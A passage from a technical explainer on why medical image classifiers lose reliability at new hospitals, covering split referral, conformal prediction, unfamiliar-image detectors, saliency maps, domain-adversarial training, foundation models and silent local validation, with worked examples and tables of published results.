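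| Prediction | Confidence within its group | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Higher | 300 | 294 |
| Healthy | Lower | 300 | 270 |
| Diseased | Lower | 200 | 140 |
| Diseased | Higher | 200 | 160 |

The model classifies 86.4% of all cases correctly. Suppose also that every positive logit is further from zero than every negative one, as can happen when a new camera raises the scores. Ordinary referral of half the cases then removes 500 predicted-healthy cases. It keeps the other 100 predicted-healthy cases, of which 98 are correct, and all 400 predicted-diseased cases, of which 300 are correct. Accuracy on the kept cases falls to 79.6%. Split referral keeps the more confident half of each group and raises accuracy to 90.8%.

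Srivastava and colleagues prove that split referral makes accuracy rise with the referral rate if the observed frequency of disease rises with the model's score. In the example, that frequency rises with the score from 2% to 10%, then 70%, then 80%.

Among the cases the model predicts to be diseased, the share of correct predictions is the share that have the disease. Referral removes the lowest-scoring of these cases, where disease is least frequent, so the share of correct predictions rises among the rest.

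Second, referral also removes the predicted-healthy cases with the highest scores. Disease is most frequent among these cases, so the share of correct predictions among the rest rises.

Third, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

accuracy = w₀ × accuracy of healthy predictions + w₁ × accuracy of diseased predictions,

where w₀ and w₁ are the two groups' shares of the retained cases. Split referral removes the same fraction of each group, so the weights stay constant. Both accuracies rise, and so does their average.

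Ordinary referral fails at the third step because it can increase the less accurate group's share of the cases the model keeps, although it doesn't lower the accuracy of either group. In the example, diseased predictions rise from 40% of all cases to 80% of those the model keeps.

The proof does not require calibrated probabilities, so it is useful at a new site. It applies to accuracy but not AUROC, and the curve can still dip by chance in a small sample.

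In the experiments, split referral also improved the AUROC. The table gives referral-curve areas for the same vision transformer with ordinary and split referral.

| Test at the new site | Measure | Ordinary referral | Split referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, India | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.964 |
| Retinal photographs, India | Accuracy | 0.917 | 0.944 |
| Chest X-rays, average of five findings | AUROC | 0.836 | 0.880 |
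| Chest X-rays, average of five findings | Balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.844 |
| Chest X-rays, consolidation only | AUROC | 0.750 | 0.864 |

Most of the AUROC gain in India came from preventing harm. The model's AUROC with no referral was already 0.951, so the average over the split-referral curve was only slightly better than leaving all the cases to the model. The accuracy gain was more useful because accuracy with no referral was lower, at 0.878. Among the chest X-ray findings, consolidation gained the most, and referral had failed most clearly there. Atelectasis and an enlarged heart, for which referral had not clearly failed, gained little.

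Split referral barely changed performance at the home site, where the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.931 to 0.929 for retinal photographs and rose from 0.983 to 0.984 for chest X-rays.

In daily use, a clinic cannot rank a patient against others who have not arrived yet, so it would have to find the two logit limits that refer the chosen share of each group in a recent batch, and update them as new cases come in. If few patients test positive, the upper limit is estimated from few cases.

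The benefit also depends on what happens to positive predictions. If the clinic already sends every patient predicted to have the disease for examination, uncertainty referral adds only patients with logits just below zero. Lowering the operating threshold would select the same patients, but they would go to an appointment instead of having a clinician read their images.

### Five versions of the same model

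The example model from the previous section gives a direct comparison. Half the patients have the disease, a tenth of the healthy patients score like diseased ones, and a new camera adds 2 to every logit. The threshold is zero. The first two columns of results cover all patients, and the last two cover those the model keeps after 70% uncertainty referral.

| Repair | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC, 70% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
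|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 75% | 0.82 | 92% |
| Temperature scaling | 99% | 75% | 0.82 | 92% |
| Subtracting 2 | 94% | 85% | 0.95 | 95% |
| Score alignment | 89% | 89% | 0.96 | 95% |
| Split referral | 99% | 75% | 0.94 | 94% |

Temperature scaling has no effect here. Subtracting 2 exactly undoes the camera's effect, but the hospital would need labels to know that 2 was the right number. Alignment gives the best referral results but lowers sensitivity to 89%, below the home site's 94%. It doesn't account for the fact that some of the high scores come from healthy patients, so it treats them as drift and lowers all the scores too far. Split referral needs no labels, doesn't change sensitivity, and prevents most of the damage to the retained cases.

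None of the repairs removes the confident false alarms. At the home site, the model would be right about nearly all the cases it kept at this referral rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, and chooses the size of the sets so that they contain the true diagnosis a stated share of the time. This share is called coverage, a different quantity from the coverage of a referral rule. The basic method for a 99% target works as follows:

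1. For each of n labelled cases, record how little probability the model gave to the true diagnosis (one minus that probability).
2. Sort these values and take the one at position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose value is no higher than q.

A two-class model gives a diagnosis when the patient's set contains exactly one, and refers the patient to a clinician when the set contains both or neither. If q is 0.9, the set contains both diagnoses whenever the probability of disease is between 0.1 and 0.9. This is the familiar referral band around one half, with its width chosen from data.

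The guarantee assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new patient's value is then equally likely to have any rank, so it is at or below q at least 99% of the time. At a new site, the model may typically give the true diagnosis less probability than it did at the original hospital. The new value then tends to rank near the top, and the method does not correct for this.

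The loss can be large. In the example model with average logits of +5 and −5, a 99% target puts the band at about ±2.4. If a new camera lowers every logit by 4, the sets still contain the true diagnosis for nearly all healthy patients but for only 86% of diseased ones. The 93% average understates the problem for diseased patients.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, found the same kind of hidden failure in vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of each disease. They calibrated several conformal methods on one collection of skin images and tested them on two others, aiming for 95% coverage. With one model, an existing method reached 96.4% coverage overall on the first outside collection, but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun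 damage.

A method called CALCoDe first uses held-out cases from the home site to find the diseases with low coverage. It then uses other home-site cases to calculate a separate, more lenient limit for those diseases. Another check sends unfamiliar images straight to a clinician. Coverage on the first outside collection, averaged over four models, was 98.9% overall and 97.0% for the worst-covered disease.

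However, the sets contained an average of 6.71 of the seven possible diagnoses, so they ruled out almost nothing. On the second outside collection, which had ordinary clinical photographs instead of magnified skin images, they contained 4.99 of five. The method also deferred 32% of those photographs on average, ranging from 1% to 83% depending on the model. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that recalibration cannot separate diseases that the model's internal descriptions do not already separate.

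The same happened with two classes, tumour and no tumour. On tissue slides from another hospital, their best model gave both answers for about three-quarters of the images it accepted. A referral system would send all of those images to a clinician. Giving both answers makes high coverage easy to reach, so a hospital should always ask for the referral rate as well.

Calibrating on local cases restores the guarantee, as long as later patients resemble those cases. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* divides the labelled patients from the new site into three groups, one to correct for prevalence, one to set the conformal limits and one to test the result. This takes many labels. A separate 99% guarantee for diseased patients needs at least 99 of them, which means screening about 4,100 patients at a prevalence of 2.4%. A 95% guarantee needs at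 least 19 diseased patients.

### Detectors of unfamiliar images

A hospital can also run a second network that looks for images unlike the training data and sends those to a clinician, whatever the classifier predicts. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, built one for retinal photographs. They trained it on photographs from Singapore's screening programme as familiar images, and on 25,000 everyday pictures and 1,200 retinal photographs from EyePACS as unfamiliar ones. They set its cut-off so that it flagged 5% or 10% of home-site test photographs.

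| Test photographs | Classifier's AUROC | Flagged, 5% cut-off | Flagged, 10% cut-off | Flagged by an ordinary network's entropy, 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 0.837 | 90.9% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Messidor | 0.910 | 17.1% | 30.8% | 2.3% |
| Mayuri (private collection) | 0.877 | 21.4% | 34.7% | 6.1% |

The detector was much better than entropy, which flagged fewer EyePACS and Messidor photographs than home-site ones. The detector also caught almost every picture that did not show a retina. But EyePACS, the only outside source it had seen in training, was also the only one for which it flagged most of the retinal photographs. At the 5% cut-off, it classed about four out of five photographs from the other two outside sources as familiar.

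Training the detector on a sample of the new site's images would probably make it recognise that site, but it would then refer nearly everyone, because every image there comes from the new camera. The clinic needs to know which of those images the classifier gets wrong. Nandy and colleagues found that the classifier's AUROC improved after they removed the flagged photographs, so the detector helped somewhat with this. The detector is best suited to catching gross problems, such as a photograph of the wrong body part, and to warning that a camera has changed.

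### Saliency maps as error flags

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Manufacturers could use it as a safety check, assuming that a prediction is less trustworthy if the heat lies outside the relevant organ. Chapagai and colleagues tested this assumption on 303,768 decisions from each of their two chest X-ray networks. For each decision, they divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. They then checked whether this ratio was higher for correct positive predictions than for false alarms.

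At the home site, heatmap values did not separate correct predictions from false alarms. For the first network, a random correct prediction had a higher heatmap value than a random false alarm 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The distance of the logit from the threshold, a simple measure of confidence, did better at 65%. In Hanoi, the heatmap value was somewhat informative, at 62%, but confidence was still better at 69%.

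Chapagai and colleagues also combined the heatmap value with confidence in a single error detector, fitted on home-site cases. For positive predictions, their results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the detector's AUROC from adding the heatmap value, for either network at any of the three sites. In Hanoi, adding it lowered the AUROC of the first network's detector by 0.023. At the home site, heat concentrated in the chest was associated with slightly more errors, so the detector learned to treat it as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was associated with fewer.

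Heatmaps add so little partly because, in networks of the first type, the map is built from the same numbers as the logit. Summed over the image, the map equals the logit up to a constant and a scale factor. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does in a real case. In Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray test, one network's heatmaps were concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident, correct detections of pneumothorax, and they showed the same pattern in all eight confident false alarms.

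Confidence was a more dependable guide than the heatmap, though still a modest one. In Hanoi, 57% of the first network's positive predictions were false alarms. The rate was 42% among the half with the most confident scores and 50% among the half with the most heat in the chest. Using the heatmap properly would also require labelled cases from each hospital, and Chapagai and colleagues recommend using those cases to set new thresholds instead.

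## When adjusting the outputs cannot rescue the model

New thresholds, recalibration and split referral all start from the scores a model has already produced. They can't help much if those scores contain too little information about the disease, and they may do harm if the hospital has too few labelled cases to choose the right adjustment. The table lists four such problems, each with a test a hospital can run on its own labelled images.

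| Problem | Test | Sign that adjusting the outputs won't be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and healthy patients get similar scores | Draw the ROC curve | The curve never reaches the sensitivity and specificity the clinic needs |
| The most confident scores are not the most reliable | Sort cases into bands by score and count the disease in each | Disease is rarer in the highest band than in the one below, or commoner in the lowest than in the one above |
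| The score follows features specific to one hospital | Hide the organ, or change only the suspected feature | The model still separates the groups without the organ, or its scores change with the feature |
| The hospital has too few labels | Refit the threshold on many random resamples of the labelled cases | Sensitivity or workload varies too much between resamples |

### Overlapping scores

Suppose the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. If we subtract a random healthy patient's score from a random diseased patient's, the difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

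AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For 90% sensitivity, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below the diseased average, which puts it d − 1.28 above the healthy average. Therefore

specificity = Φ(d − 1.28).

The table applies this to the AUROCs of Nazim-E-Alam's pneumonia model.

| Test images | AUROC | d | Specificity at 90% sensitivity | False alarms per 1,000 healthy children |
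|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou (home) | 0.976 | 2.80 | 93.5% | 65 |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 1.18 | 46.0% | 540 |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0.92 | 35.8% | 642 |

Recalibration in Bangladesh gave a sensitivity of 88.3% and a specificity of 47.9%. At that sensitivity, the formula predicts a specificity of 49.6%, so the overlap alone can explain nearly all the false alarms. More local labels would have made the threshold steadier but would barely have raised the average specificity.

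Real scores are seldom exactly normal, but a looser limit applies to any distribution if disease becomes steadily more common as the score rises. The ROC curve then bulges outwards, so the area under it is at least the area under two straight lines joining any point on the curve to its two ends. The area under the lines equals the average of sensitivity and specificity at that point, so this average cannot exceed the AUROC. At 90% sensitivity, specificity could therefore be at most 70% in Bangladesh and 58% in Vietnam.

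No new threshold can get past these limits, and neither can a recalibration that keeps the scores in order.

Changing the threshold didn't help Mardhani's model much when it moved from APTOS to DDR, where its AUROC was 0.58. At the threshold with the best average of sensitivity and specificity, it missed 585 of 844 diseased cases and wrongly flagged 163 others. At a threshold of 0.01, it missed only 10 but flagged 1,018 of the 1,034 photographs without referable disease. A different measure of uncertainty didn't help much either. Referring the 20% of cases with the highest variance left 478 missed cases, compared with 519 when the 20% with the highest entropy were referred.

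The same formula gives a rough minimum AUROC for meeting a clinic's target. If the scores of diseased and healthy patients are normally distributed with equal spread, a model needs an AUROC of about 0.91 to reach the British standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity at some threshold. A small local test can show that a model falls short. With 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.89, which is entirely below 0.91.

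### Confident scores that are less reliable

Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 labelled patients into four bands by score. The model predicts disease in the top two.

| Score | Patients | With disease | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Low | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| High | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Highest | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Half of the 300 positive predictions are right. If split referral sends on half of these patients, starting with the lowest scores, it removes 150 from the "high" band. Of the remaining 150 patients, 60 have the disease, so the share of correct positive predictions falls from 50% to 40%. The proof that split referral raises accuracy doesn't apply here, because it requires disease to become more common as the score rises. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this condition may fail under a more severe shift.

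Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't fix this either. Isotonic regression, a common method, replaces scores with observed frequencies but never gives a higher score a lower probability. Here it would give both top bands a probability of 50%, which is correct on average but erases the difference between a 60% risk and a 30% risk.

A hospital could break the order and assign the top band 30%, but it would need enough labels to be sure that the drop is real. With 30 diseased patients out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the top band runs from about 21% to 40%. With 3 out of 10, it runs from 7% to 65%, so the drop could easily be chance.

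### Scores that follow hospital-specific features

A model may base part of its score on something that accompanied the disease at its home site, such as a marker on the film. Suppose the marker adds 3 to the logit. One patient has a logit of +2 because of signs of disease in the lungs. Another has healthy lungs that would give a logit of −1, but the marker raises it to +2. Any threshold or recalibration treats these two patients alike because their scores are the same.

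Hiding the lungs, as Nazim-E-Alam did, can't show whether the model relies on the surroundings when the lungs are visible. Adding the suspected marker to healthy images, or removing it from diseased ones, tests this more directly because nothing else changes.

Zhang and colleagues may have found a real case of this problem. For pneumothorax, their DenseNet had a higher AUROC than their ResNet on Stanford's X-rays (0.935 against 0.914) but a lower one in Boston (0.810 against 0.836). The DenseNet's heatmaps concentrated on the upper right lung in both correct detections and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect the DenseNet learned where pneumothorax tends to occur at Stanford, where doctors may cause it when they insert a catheter on the right side. The ResNet's heatmaps varied more and covered both lungs, and the ResNet made four confident false alarms, compared with the DenseNet's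 eight.

The evidence is weak because the Stanford test had only 202 X-rays and the two networks' confidence intervals overlap at both sites. Among the Boston X-rays that showed no other finding, the DenseNet still had the higher AUROC, though only 20 of these patients had a pneumothorax. Heatmaps also show which region of an X-ray influenced a network's output, but not which feature in that region did. Comparing the DenseNet's sensitivity for left-sided and right-sided pneumothorax would be a better test.

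### Too few local labels

Even when a good threshold exists, a hospital may not have enough diseased patients to find it. The next table uses the same normal scores as before. The hospital sets its threshold so that 90% of its labelled diseased patients score at or above it. Each range covers the true specificity that would result from 95% of such samples.

| AUROC | Specificity, 20 diseased patients | Specificity, 100 diseased patients |
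|---|---|---|
| 0.976 | 83–99% | 89–97% |
| 0.798 | 25–76% | 34–60% |
| 0.742 | 18–67% | 25–50% |

A shortage of labels does more harm when the classes overlap. Many healthy patients then score near the threshold, so an error in setting it changes the result for many of them, whereas it would affect few if the classes were far apart. With 20 diseased patients and an AUROC of 0.798, the clinic might have to examine a quarter of its healthy patients or three-quarters of them, and it couldn't know which in advance.

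A cut-off for uncertainty referral is easier to set because it requires no diagnoses. If a hospital uses m recent cases to choose a cut-off at which the model should keep a share c of cases, the actual share is typically off by about √(c(1 − c)/m), according to Rabanser and Papernot. A hospital that plans to refer 20% of cases and sets the cut-off on 100 could refer anywhere from 12% to 28%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 17.5% to 22.5%.

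### Five sources of the shortfall

Rabanser and Papernot's paper gives a more general account of what limits uncertainty referral. They show that the gap between a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the accuracy of a perfect ordering is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- **Ambiguity.** Some images do not settle the diagnosis, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong.
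- **Limits of the model.** The network may be too simple to learn the best rule.
- **Ranking error.** The model keeps some cases that are less likely to be right than cases it refers.
- **Sampling error.** A finite test set gives an imprecise measurement. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases.
- **Training and shift.** Training may stop short of the best solution, and the new site's images may differ from the home site's.

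For a given coverage, the ranking error is the accuracy on the most reliable cases the model could have kept, minus the accuracy on those it did keep. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, accuracy was 85% among the 300 most confident predictions, 95% among the next 300 and 80% among the other 400. We assume that every prediction within a group is equally likely to be right.

At a 70% referral rate, the model keeps the 85% group when it could have kept the 95% group, so ranking error can account for 10 of the 15 percentage points in the gap. At a 40% referral rate, the model keeps the two best groups, so its ranking error is zero, but the gap is still 10 points. Reordering the groups could not improve accuracy at that rate, so a hospital would need a model that makes better predictions or finds differences within the groups.

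The sum of the five terms is only an upper limit on the gap, and a single change can affect several of them, so the terms cannot be read as shares of the gap. The published formula for the model's limits can also give a large value when the model is right, because it takes the difference between the chance that a prediction is right and the chance of disease. For a healthy patient whom the model correctly clears, these chances are close to 1 and 0, respectively.

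If recalibration doesn't change how the model's predictions rank by confidence, the model keeps the same cases as before at any given referral rate, so its accuracy on them cannot change. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on everyday photographs with three kinds of network. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks (an ensemble) reduced the gap the most. Ensembles helped less on the Indian retinal photographs.

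Temperature scaling can reorder images by confidence when there are more than two classes, but only slightly. In one of the paper's three-class examples, one image has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. A temperature of 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Such reversals require an unusual combination of logits.

The paper also tests whether a better ranking is possible. The researchers trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether each answer was wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence doesn't capture. On an easy collection of photographs, the second network brought almost no improvement. On two harder collections, it did clearly better than an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but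 its advantage over an ensemble was much smaller. To run this test on its own images, a hospital would need the manufacturer to give it access to the internal features.

Rabanser and Papernot studied a real change of hospital using Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection, by training on images from some hospitals and testing on another. The new hospital's accuracy curve fell well below the curve for a perfect ordering, and in their other tests the gap grew as the shift became more severe. They conclude that referral no longer isolates the easy cases under shift. The Camelyon17 experiment shows that the gap exists but doesn't separate the five terms or test a repair.

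*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* compared training methods on the same collection. The best referral results came from an ensemble trained with distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for data that differ from the training set. This suggests that better training can recover some of the referral performance that recalibration cannot.

### Why adding a constant is different

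Subtracting a constant from every logit can improve uncertainty referral, as the previous section showed. This is consistent with the result on calibration, which applies only when the order of confidence stays the same. In a two-class model, subtracting a constant keeps the order of the logits but can change the order of confidence. It also changes the diagnosis for any patient whose logit crosses zero, whereas Rabanser and Papernot's result assumes that the diagnoses stay fixed.

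Their closest discussion is of vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logits separately. They advise against it because an earlier study found that it worsened the ranking of errors. That study tested classifiers with many classes, so it provides little evidence about using a single constant to undo a known shift between two classes.

The constant can't separate a healthy patient with a logit of +6 from a diseased patient with the same logit. Separating them requires changing the model.

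### Training a model to ignore the site

Domain-adversarial training needs labelled images from the home site and unlabelled images from the new one. Srivastava and colleagues used a network with three parts. An encoder turns each image into a list of features, a classifier predicts the diagnosis from those features, and a site predictor guesses which hospital the image came from. Each round of training has four steps:

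1. Pass a mixture of home-site and new-site images through the encoder.
2. Measure the classifier's errors on the home-site images, which have labels.
3. Measure the site predictor's errors on all the images.
4. Adjust the classifier to improve the diagnosis, the site predictor to improve its guesses, and the encoder to help the classifier but hinder the site predictor.

The encoder therefore tries to reduce

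diagnosis loss − λ × site-prediction loss,

where λ sets the strength of the second aim. In practice, the software reverses the sign of the site predictor's training signal before passing it back to the encoder. In the earlier simulation with two features, this teaches the model to rely on the feature that separates the classes and ignore the one that separates the sites.

The researchers used 733 unlabelled photographs from India and 89,795 unlabelled X-rays from ChestX-ray14, and chose λ using only home-site labels. The table compares the result with an ordinary vision transformer and three other ways of training it. Each number is the area under the AUROC referral curve.

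| Training method | Retina, India | Retina, home | Chest, new site | Chest, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.868 | 0.931 | 0.836 | 0.983 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.979 | 0.900 | 0.882 | 0.986 |
| Importance weighting | 0.851 | 0.921 | 0.822 | 0.980 |
| Domain-adversarial and importance weighting | 0.907 | 0.921 | 0.817 | 0.978 |
| One-sided prediction | 0.805 | 0.939 | 0.804 | 0.983 |

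One-sided prediction trains a separate classifier for each answer and refers a case when none is confident. It had one of the best retinal results at the home site and the worst in India, so a developer who compared methods only at the home site might have chosen it.

Domain-adversarial training gave the best results at both new sites. It reduced calibration error from 0.104 to 0.039 in India and from 0.205 to 0.152 on the chest X-rays. However, the AUROC in India with no referral hardly changed, from 0.951 to 0.949. The training made the model's confidence more trustworthy but didn't improve how it ranked patients, so these results don't show that it can fix overlapping classes.

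For chest X-rays, split referral did almost as well, with an area of 0.880, and needed no retraining. The benefit over split referral was larger in India, where accuracy averaged over the curve was 0.960 compared with 0.944. If one model must serve both sites, a hospital would have to weigh that gain against the loss at the home site.

Unlabelled images from the new site are not enough by themselves. Contrastive pretraining used the same Indian photographs, and referral still failed.

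A difference in prevalence also limits how far the training should go. If it made the features from the two countries indistinguishable, the classifier would flag the same share of photographs in each. About 19% of the American photographs and 41% of the Indian ones show referable disease, so a model that flagged 19% in both countries would miss more than half of the diseased Indian patients. A model that flagged 41% would raise false alarms for at least a quarter of the healthy Americans. The real training only discourages differences between the features and need not go this far, but this conflict may partly explain the weaker results at home.

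### Weighting images that resemble the new site

Importance weighting also uses unlabelled images from the new site, but it leaves the differences between sites in place. It gives more influence to home-site images that look like new-site ones:

1. Train a site predictor on images from both sites.
2. For each home-site image, record the predicted probability g that it came from the new site.
3. Give the image a weight of g / (1 − g).
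4. Train the diagnostic model on the home-site labels, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

An image with g = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, one with g = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with g = 0.99 gets a weight of 99. The method works best when the two sites overlap enough for many home-site images to have moderate weights.

If the sites are easy to tell apart, a few unusual images can dominate the training. Suppose 990 home-site images each have a weight of 0.1 and another 10 each have a weight of 99. A standard measure of the effective number of images is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 12, so training on these 1,000 images is roughly like training on a dozen.

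With the default learning rate of 0.001, which sets the size of each training step, importance weighting did slightly worse than ordinary training at both new sites. Srivastava and colleagues then lowered the rate to 0.0001 for the retinal models. Referral in India improved greatly with importance weighting, both alone and combined with domain-adversarial training. However, the AUROC curve for importance weighting alone still had a dip, and both models became much worse at their home site.

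This sensitivity makes the method hard to use without local labels. A developer who chose the learning rate by its results on the home data would pick the higher one, which fails in India. The developer can compute the weights from the unlabelled images, but can't tell from them which version of the model works.

### Retraining the last layer

If a hospital has many labelled images, retraining only the last layer may be enough. Mardhani's transferred model had an AUROC of 0.58 on DDR, while an ordinary last layer trained on 8,765 labelled DDR photographs reached 0.87 with the same frozen RETFound features. The two layers were of different types, so the comparison isn't exact, but the features contained information about disease in DDR that the transferred layer did not use.

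Under the normal model, even an AUROC of 0.87 would give only about 62% specificity at 90% sensitivity. In Bangladesh, retraining the last block of the pneumonia model with a few hundred labels did not improve on recalibration. Neither result shows how many labels a hospital would need.

### Do pretrained models transfer better?

Developers increasingly start from foundation models, large networks pretrained on very many images. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten, 2026) tested whether starting from these models helps at a new site. The researchers kept three pretrained networks fixed, trained the same kind of small classifier on top of each using 3,662 Indian photographs, and tested the classifiers on 1,744 French photographs from Messidor-2. The last column applies the normal model to the French AUROC.

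| Network | Pretraining images | AUROC, India (home) | AUROC, France | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical images with text | 0.985 | 0.915 | 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Everyday photographs | 0.981 | 0.745 | 36% |
| RETFound | Retinal images | 0.984 | 0.697 | 29% |

The home results were almost identical, but in France only MedSigLIP stayed above the 0.91 needed for the British standard. RETFound did worst, although its developers had pretrained it on about 1.6 million retinal images. In a separate test on all five grades, the classifiers built on RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 recognised none of the 270 French photographs with mild retinopathy, and the MedSigLIP classifier recognised about 15%.

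Temperature scaling fitted in India changed calibration error in France by at most 0.014. RETFound had the lowest calibration error in France, 0.086, but also the lowest AUROC. Poyrazer and colleagues explain that its probabilities clustered near the decision boundary, so they were never far from the observed frequencies but distinguished patients poorly. A hospital choosing a model by calibration error alone would therefore have picked the least useful one.

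The comparison may favour MedSigLIP. It received images with four times as many pixels, and its pretraining data, which are partly secret, may include some of the test photographs. Freezing the networks also puts RETFound at a disadvantage. It learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and features learned this way often need further training before a small classifier can use them. When RETFound's developers trained the whole network on the Indian photographs, its AUROC on Messidor-2 was 0.822.

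That is still well below the 0.959 to 0.974 that Jaskari and colleagues' networks achieved on Messidor-2 after training on 35,126 American photographs. The training sets differ too much for a fair comparison of the networks, but a retinal foundation model clearly doesn't make up for every weakness in the labelled data.

More pretraining does not reliably fix referral either. In *Knowing When Not to Predict*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) saved copies of a network at several stages of self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabelled images, and then trained each copy the same way to grade diabetic retinopathy. Pretraining improved uncertainty-based referral over training from scratch. But once accuracy had levelled off, referral could still change markedly from one copy to the next, and longer pretraining did not consistently improve it. A developer who chose the most accurate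 copy could therefore miss one that refers better.

*Reliability-Aware Benchmarking of Self-Supervised Learning in Histopathology Under 1-10% Label Regimes* (2026) found that in tissue images, too, a higher AUROC did not always bring more reliable confidence, and models could stay highly confident on images that differed from their training data. The paper suggests that pretraining teaches a network to produce similar features for altered copies of an image, but that this does not necessarily lower its confidence on unfamiliar images. Calibration generally improved with more labelled images.

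The variety of the training images may matter more than the pretraining method. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* cites earlier research on everyday photographs, which found that robustness to artificial distortions did not carry over to natural changes. In that research, the main known remedy was training on larger and more varied data. Blurring or recolouring home-site images may therefore be a poor substitute for photographs from other hospitals and cameras.

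## How to decide whether to use the model, and how to watch it

A hospital that can't retrain a model has to decide whether the existing version is good enough for its patients. Published results aren't enough to decide this, because sensitivity and false alarm rates at a preset threshold vary widely between hospitals. The hospital needs to test the model on its own cases before using it, and to keep checking it afterwards.

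### How much results vary at a preset threshold

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a program called hChestXR on 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. They kept the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50 and used CT scans to confirm the findings.

| Finding | Sensitivity, all hospitals | Sensitivity, by hospital | Specificity, by hospital | Share of flags that were right, by hospital |
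|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 84% | 69–91% | 81–95% | 14–89% |
| Consolidation | 77% | 43–86% | 73–92% | 7–72% |
| Nodule or mass | 77% | 58–83% | 83–94% | 13–69% |

The lowest figures for effusion all seem to come from one hospital in Istanbul. The published ranges imply that the program found 9 of the 13 effusions at this hospital and raised about 55 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven was correct. Effusion was much rarer there (4% of patients) than at the other three hospitals (26% to 33%), which explains much of the difference in the share of flags that were correct. The low sensitivity could be due to chance, since 9 out of 13 has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 87%. All the patients had also needed a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray.

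A locked threshold can also make a model flag too many cases, whereas the Guangzhou pneumonia model flagged almost no one abroad. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections, fixed each network's threshold on the collection it was trained on, and applied it to the other three. A ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 76% on that collection. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%. The network flagged nearly every image whatever its label, so wrong labels can't explain this result, although two radiologists often disagreed with the public labels.

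Choosing a new threshold at each site removes one source of variation, but much variation remains. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* tested ten models on 466,135 X-rays in 12 collections. For the nine models that produced scores, the researchers set a separate threshold for each collection and finding to give 95% sensitivity. At those thresholds, the best two models, MAVL and MedKLIP, had an average specificity of only 37%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the finding, a model with that sensitivity and specificity would flag 662 of every 1,000 patients, 567 of them wrongly.

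The models also did worse on hospitals' own collections than on public ones. Specificity was lower by 0.13 for MAVL, 0.15 for a DenseNet and 0.09 for MedKLIP. Part of this gap may exist because the DenseNet's developers had trained it on most of the public collections. The ranking of models changed between countries, so a hospital can't assume that the model with the best average will be best for its patients. In Spain, a ResNet came first with a specificity of 48%, and MAVL came fourth with 40%.

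### Testing the model before it affects patients

The hospital can avoid risk to patients by running the model silently. Clinicians read every image as usual and don't see the model's output. The whole test has seven steps:

1. Before seeing any results, write down what the model is for, the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, and the largest number of referrals the clinic can handle.
2. Run the model silently on consecutive patients with its threshold locked. Record the raw scores, refused images, camera and software version.
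3. Have clinicians diagnose a sample of the cases without seeing the model's output. Include cases about which the model was confident.
4. Measure sensitivity, specificity and the alert rate at the locked threshold, and draw the referral curve.
5. If the results are poor, plot the logits of diseased and healthy patients to find the cause.
6. Fit a repair on one part of the labelled sample and test it on another.
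7. Adopt the model, restrict its use or reject it.

The contract should guarantee the hospital access to the model's raw scores. Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no outputs, so they could not measure calibration or try another threshold. A hospital with only those outputs could test positive referral but could not draw a referral curve.

Sampling consecutive patients matters because archives often contain an unusually high share of severe or interesting cases. The sample should also include patients whose images the software rejected, since these patients add to the workload.

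### Which cases to label

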